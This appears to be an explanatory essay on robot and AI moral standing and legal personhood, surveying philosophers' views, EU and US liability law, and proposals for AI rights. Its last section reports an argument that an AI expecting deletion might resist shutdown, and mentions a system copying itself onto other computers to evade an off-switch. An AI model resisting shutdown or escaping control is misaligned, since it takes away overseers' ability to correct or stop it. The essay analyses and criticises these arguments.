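Amanda Sharkey replies that wrongly believing robots have feelings can do serious harm. People might care for machines that don't need it, or risk their lives to rescue one. They might also trust robots with children or old people because they believe the robots care. These are good reasons not to divert money from animal welfare to robot welfare, but they don't count against precautions that take little money or effort. She thinks encouraging people to hurt lifelike robots is probably a bad idea, though her reason is that it could make the people crueller.

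David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, would give up the first premise. On his relational view, a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it, not on what it can feel. A companion robot with a name and a place in someone's home could therefore have moral standing. The philosopher Vincent Müller objects that a cherished pencil would then have it too. Gunkel could reply that a pencil doesn't respond to anyone, but that would make moral standing depend on a property of the robot, which his view rejects.

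The relational view also gives Noel Sharkey reason for suspicion, because if people's attachment to a robot creates moral standing, a manufacturer can give a product that standing by adding big eyes and a name.

Tony Prescott, another Sheffield roboticist, makes a more modest case in *Robots are not just tools* (2017). He accepts that most present robots are little more than tools, but he expects new kinds of machine with psychological capacities once thought unique to complex animals. His view is compatible with almost everything Noel Sharkey said about the robots of his day. The two differ over whether to plan for such machines. Bryson answers that nobody needs to build a robot that suffers, and that owners should know theirs doesn't.

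### Language models

Someone wrote Sophia's keynote in Mauritius, but a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can compose new sentences on almost any subject. Bryson warned in 2018 that "puppet" would become a worse and worse metaphor as AI improved. An organiser who uses a language model may have no script to disclose, but can still disclose who built the system and who gave it instructions.

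In 2009 Noel Sharkey spoke of language programs that search databases for suitable sentences, and he told The Independent that robots were "dumb machines." Neither description fits current language models. But his doubts about whether robots have feelings don't depend on those descriptions, because intelligence and sentience are different. A trout, for example, may feel pain even though it can't hold a conversation.

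Lawmakers are also likely to make a different mistake now. In 2018, someone impressed by Sophia overestimated what AI could do. Today, a person impressed by a chatbot may be right about its abilities and wrong only in thinking it has feelings.

Conversation is poor evidence of those feelings. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain and grief, so a model could produce a moving description whether or not it felt anything. Smids' point about the robot dog therefore still applies, but less directly, because nobody chose the chatbot's sentence the way engineers chose the dog's whimper.

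The animal criteria don't settle the matter either. A chatbot has no wound to guard or heart rate to measure, so failing those tests reveals little. Researchers can still test for Birch's trade-offs by offering a model a choice between avoiding a supposedly painful penalty and winning points, but the model may have learned from human writing how a creature in pain would choose.

Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues that agnosticism is the only "justifiable stance" on whether AI is conscious, because no valid test will be available for the foreseeable future. If he is right, the second premise should be that nobody knows whether these systems are sentient, and it no longer follows that they lack moral standing. That leaves Sebo's question of how much weight to give a possibility that nobody can rule out.

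McClelland, who is agnostic about AI consciousness, warns that AI companies could exploit the gap in knowledge to market their products as the next level of AI cleverness. He also warns that an emotional bond with something people wrongly believe to be conscious could be "existentially toxic."

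## What lawmakers have decided about AI personhood since 2018

The European Commission never proposed electronic persons. It published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, two weeks after Politico reported on the open letter. The strategy mentions the Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations on civil law rules on robotics" but not legal personality. Pagallo noticed the same omission in the press release.

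Nothing in the strategy indicates that the letter influenced it, despite the timing. The Commission had already evaluated the 1985 directive on defective products and made a first assessment of how well liability law works for AI. It promised guidance on the directive by mid-2019, a report on gaps in the rules and help from an expert group. Officials might well have chosen to repair existing law without the letter. They left electronic persons out of the strategy but hadn't rejected the idea.

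At the launch, a journalist asked whether robots would have human rights. Andrus Ansip, the commissioner for the digital single market, answered that he didn't think his vacuum cleaner needed them, as Embling (2018) reported in *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*. His joke didn't address the Parliament's request in clause 59(f), which was about compensation.

### The expert group's reasons

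The first full answer came from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts appointed by the Commission. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group concluded that legal personality for autonomous systems was "not necessary" for liability purposes.

Their main reason was that a court can generally trace the harm to a risk that an existing person or company is responsible for, even when the machine acts entirely on its own. Where it can't, they preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of legal person.

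Like Chesterman, the experts saw no practical use in giving a robot duties but no assets. If lawmakers attached a fund to the robot, the fund would in effect cap liability. The experts expected victims to respond by suing whoever was behind the robot, as creditors do with companies without assets. They called this "piercing the electronic veil." A robot that acquired its own assets would also need the legal capacity to make transactions, which legislators would have to define.

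The experts illustrated the problem with a fully autonomous car that is liable instead of its operator. If the car has too little money or insurance, accident victims have a strong incentive to pursue the person who benefits from the car. If its funds cover as much as existing insurance does, making the car a legal person changes nothing.

This is close to Sharkey's worry about liability, but the experts didn't repeat his accusation that manufacturers wanted electronic persons. In their example, the operator rather than the manufacturer avoids liability. They cited the open letter only to show that the Parliament's proposal had been controversial.

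They also limited their answer to liability and took no position on company law, including whether an AI system could sit on a board.

Instead of electronic personhood, the experts recommended strict liability for operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm in public places. They defined an operator as someone who benefits from the technology and controls its risk. A machine may have two operators, one who decides when and where to use it and another who keeps updating its software and providing the services it needs. Strict liability should fall on whichever has more control. The experts named delivery and cleaning robots as candidates for strict liability, under which a cyclist or pedestrian hit by one would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

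### The Parliament changes its position

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that dropped the idea of electronic persons. The resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, states that harm from AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems" and concludes that it is not necessary to give those systems legal personality.

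In 2020 the European Parliament was still worried about machines whose behaviour nobody can explain, and thought it might be very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harmful act to a particular human input or design decision. In 2017 that worry had led it to suggest electronic personhood for robots. This time it said the law can get around the difficulty by holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

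The members called legal personhood for AI systems "not necessary," which is weaker than ruling it out permanently. In a recital of the draft regulation attached to the resolution, they recommended starting any reform with the clarification that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience." That rejects personhood under the proposed rules, but it wouldn't stop a later Parliament from reconsidering.

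The draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to buy insurance. For other systems, courts would presume the operator was at fault unless it proved it had met its duty of care. The members also opposed using a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance. Such a scheme is relevant to Sharkey's complaint because taxpayers could end up covering what the makers and operators of robots did not pay.

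The members listed the expert group's report among the documents they had considered, but not the open letter, though the letter may still have influenced them.

The Parliament took the same position on intellectual property that day, according to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that the Parliament was wrong to refuse. They framed the choice as one between writing new law and patching existing law. By that description, Europe chose to patch, which can be enough if it leaves someone to sue who is able to pay.

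### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, advised states in 2021 that "AI systems should not be given legal personality." In its recommendation on the ethics of AI, quoted by Inter Press Service, it reasoned that ultimate responsibility must always lie with "natural or legal persons."

Inter Press Service says that phrase means humans, but legal persons include companies. A state can follow the recommendation by holding an AI company responsible, without blaming a particular employee. Bryson had good grounds for citing the recommendation against Diella, Albania's AI minister, but it isn't binding, so it could not by itself have made the appointment unlawful.

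### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability directive. The Parliament approved the new text in March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it that October, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

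The burden of proof stays with the injured person, as under the 1985 directive. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if any of these conditions holds:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
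- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

In cases involving complex technology, the court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. It can presume the causal link on the same basis. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The pedestrian with 800,000 euros of losses did better to claim against the robot's 300,000-euro fund whenever her chance of proving a defect was below 37.5 percent. If the directive's presumptions raised that chance from 25 to 60 percent, her claim against the manufacturer would be worth 480,000 euros on average instead of 200,000, making it a better choice than the fund. The 60 percent is invented, and courts have not yet shown how generously they will apply the presumptions. Still, the directive addresses the problem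 of proof that made electronic persons look useful, and it keeps the manufacturer liable.

Another article, even closer to Sharkey's concern, bars member states from letting a contract or national law limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. A country that made robots legal persons therefore still couldn't use a robot's fund to cap what the manufacturer owes for a defect.

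The directive will still leave some accidents uncovered. If the robot was as safe as people could expect and hit the pedestrian anyway, it was not defective and she cannot claim compensation under the directive. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The expert group had advised against allowing that defence for new digital technologies, and cases involving self-learning machines seem likely to test it. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions.

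The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, so two identical robots could fall under different rules depending on when each was sold.

### The abandoned AI liability directive

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, which would have covered claims based on fault, such as a claim against a business that used an AI system carelessly. According to the European Parliament's account of the proposal's history, *AI liability directive*, victims would have benefited from a rebuttable presumption of causality, and courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal was milder than the strict liability that the Parliament had requested in 2020.

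The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement." Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris in which the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor before the speech. In May, the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

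Europe refused to make AI a legal person, but it also failed to adopt one of the laws meant to make personhood unnecessary. People harmed by a careless user of AI therefore still depend mostly on national law.

### Bans and liability shields in the United States

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The three laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's list includes weather and astronomical objects.

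Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, went further. Its original version declared AI systems nonsentient and barred them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. Legislators can't settle by vote whether a machine feels anything, but they can deny it legal status without answering that question.

Simple bans on AI personhood may also fail to close the loophole Shawn Bayern described, in which an AI system acts through a company with no human members, without becoming a legal person itself. Ohio's proposal to bar AI systems from serving as company officers would come closer to closing it.

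A 2026 Illinois bill is a better test of Sharkey's fear because it would shield AI developers from some liability without making AI a person. Developers would get directly what Sharkey accused manufacturers of seeking through electronic persons. A state that bans AI personhood could still pass such a shield. Victims could do worse than under the Parliament's old idea, which would have required an electronic person to have a fund. If a shield like this covered the pedestrian's accident and no insurance replaced her lost claim, she would recover nothing, instead of the 300,000 euros she would get from the robot.

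Without such a shield, a developer may remain liable even when its software acts with little human direction. If a company's AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into another firm's systems, that firm could sue the company and argue that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It wouldn't need to show that anyone had foreseen each step.

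A court might reject that argument, as the European Parliament feared in 2017. But if the agents were legal persons, the developer could also defend itself by arguing, like the maker of Chesterman's self-driving car, that the machines should pay.

### Proposals for AI personhood and rights

A proposal in Argentina went in the opposite direction and brought AI personhood back into public discussion in mid-2026. That June, Boykey Sidley (2026), in the *Crossed Wires* column for South Africa's Daily Maverick, asked how a legal system designed for humans could hold autonomous AI responsible. He began with a campaign to protect Antarctica from damage by making it a legal person. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Antarctica has no manufacturer that could use its personhood to avoid a lawsuit.

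Alexander and Simon (2026) make the most developed recent case for rights in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They answer a worry about safety, not compensation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and others fear that an AI system with rights would be harder to shut down if it became dangerous.

Alexander and Simon consider the hardest case, in which American law recognises some future AI system as a natural person, a status now reserved for humans, with something like a right to continued existence. Clause 59(f) offered far less. They argue that courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety, and that due process, the legal requirement of fair procedures, governs how the state may restrict someone's rights. On their reading, the law would probably make permanent deletion hard to justify. But in almost every case relevant to safety, it would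 allow a reversible shutdown, in which the operator saves the system's state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The law could require every such system to have an off-switch, subject to regular safety reviews.

They also argue on strategic grounds that, although switching off an AI system without rights involves less paperwork, a system that expects to be deleted at its owner's discretion has a reason to resist. It may cooperate if it expects a fair review and a possible return, and the legal procedure could then take less effort than the struggle it avoids.

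The legal argument is more convincing than the strategic one. Police can detain a person with full human rights, so a right to exist doesn't imply a right to stay switched on. The strategic argument works only if the AI system cares about its own survival and trusts humans to restart it. A suspension that never ends would look much like deletion. A system that had copied itself onto other computers might also not respond to the off-switch, though that danger exists whether or not the system has rights.

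Alexander and Simon don't advocate rights for current systems. They judge that language models fail the leading criteria for natural personhood, which usually include sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and they don't recommend building systems that would meet them. They call their proposal a "plan B" in case someone builds one anyway. Lawmakers would still have to decide separately whether the company that built the system must pay for the damage it caused.
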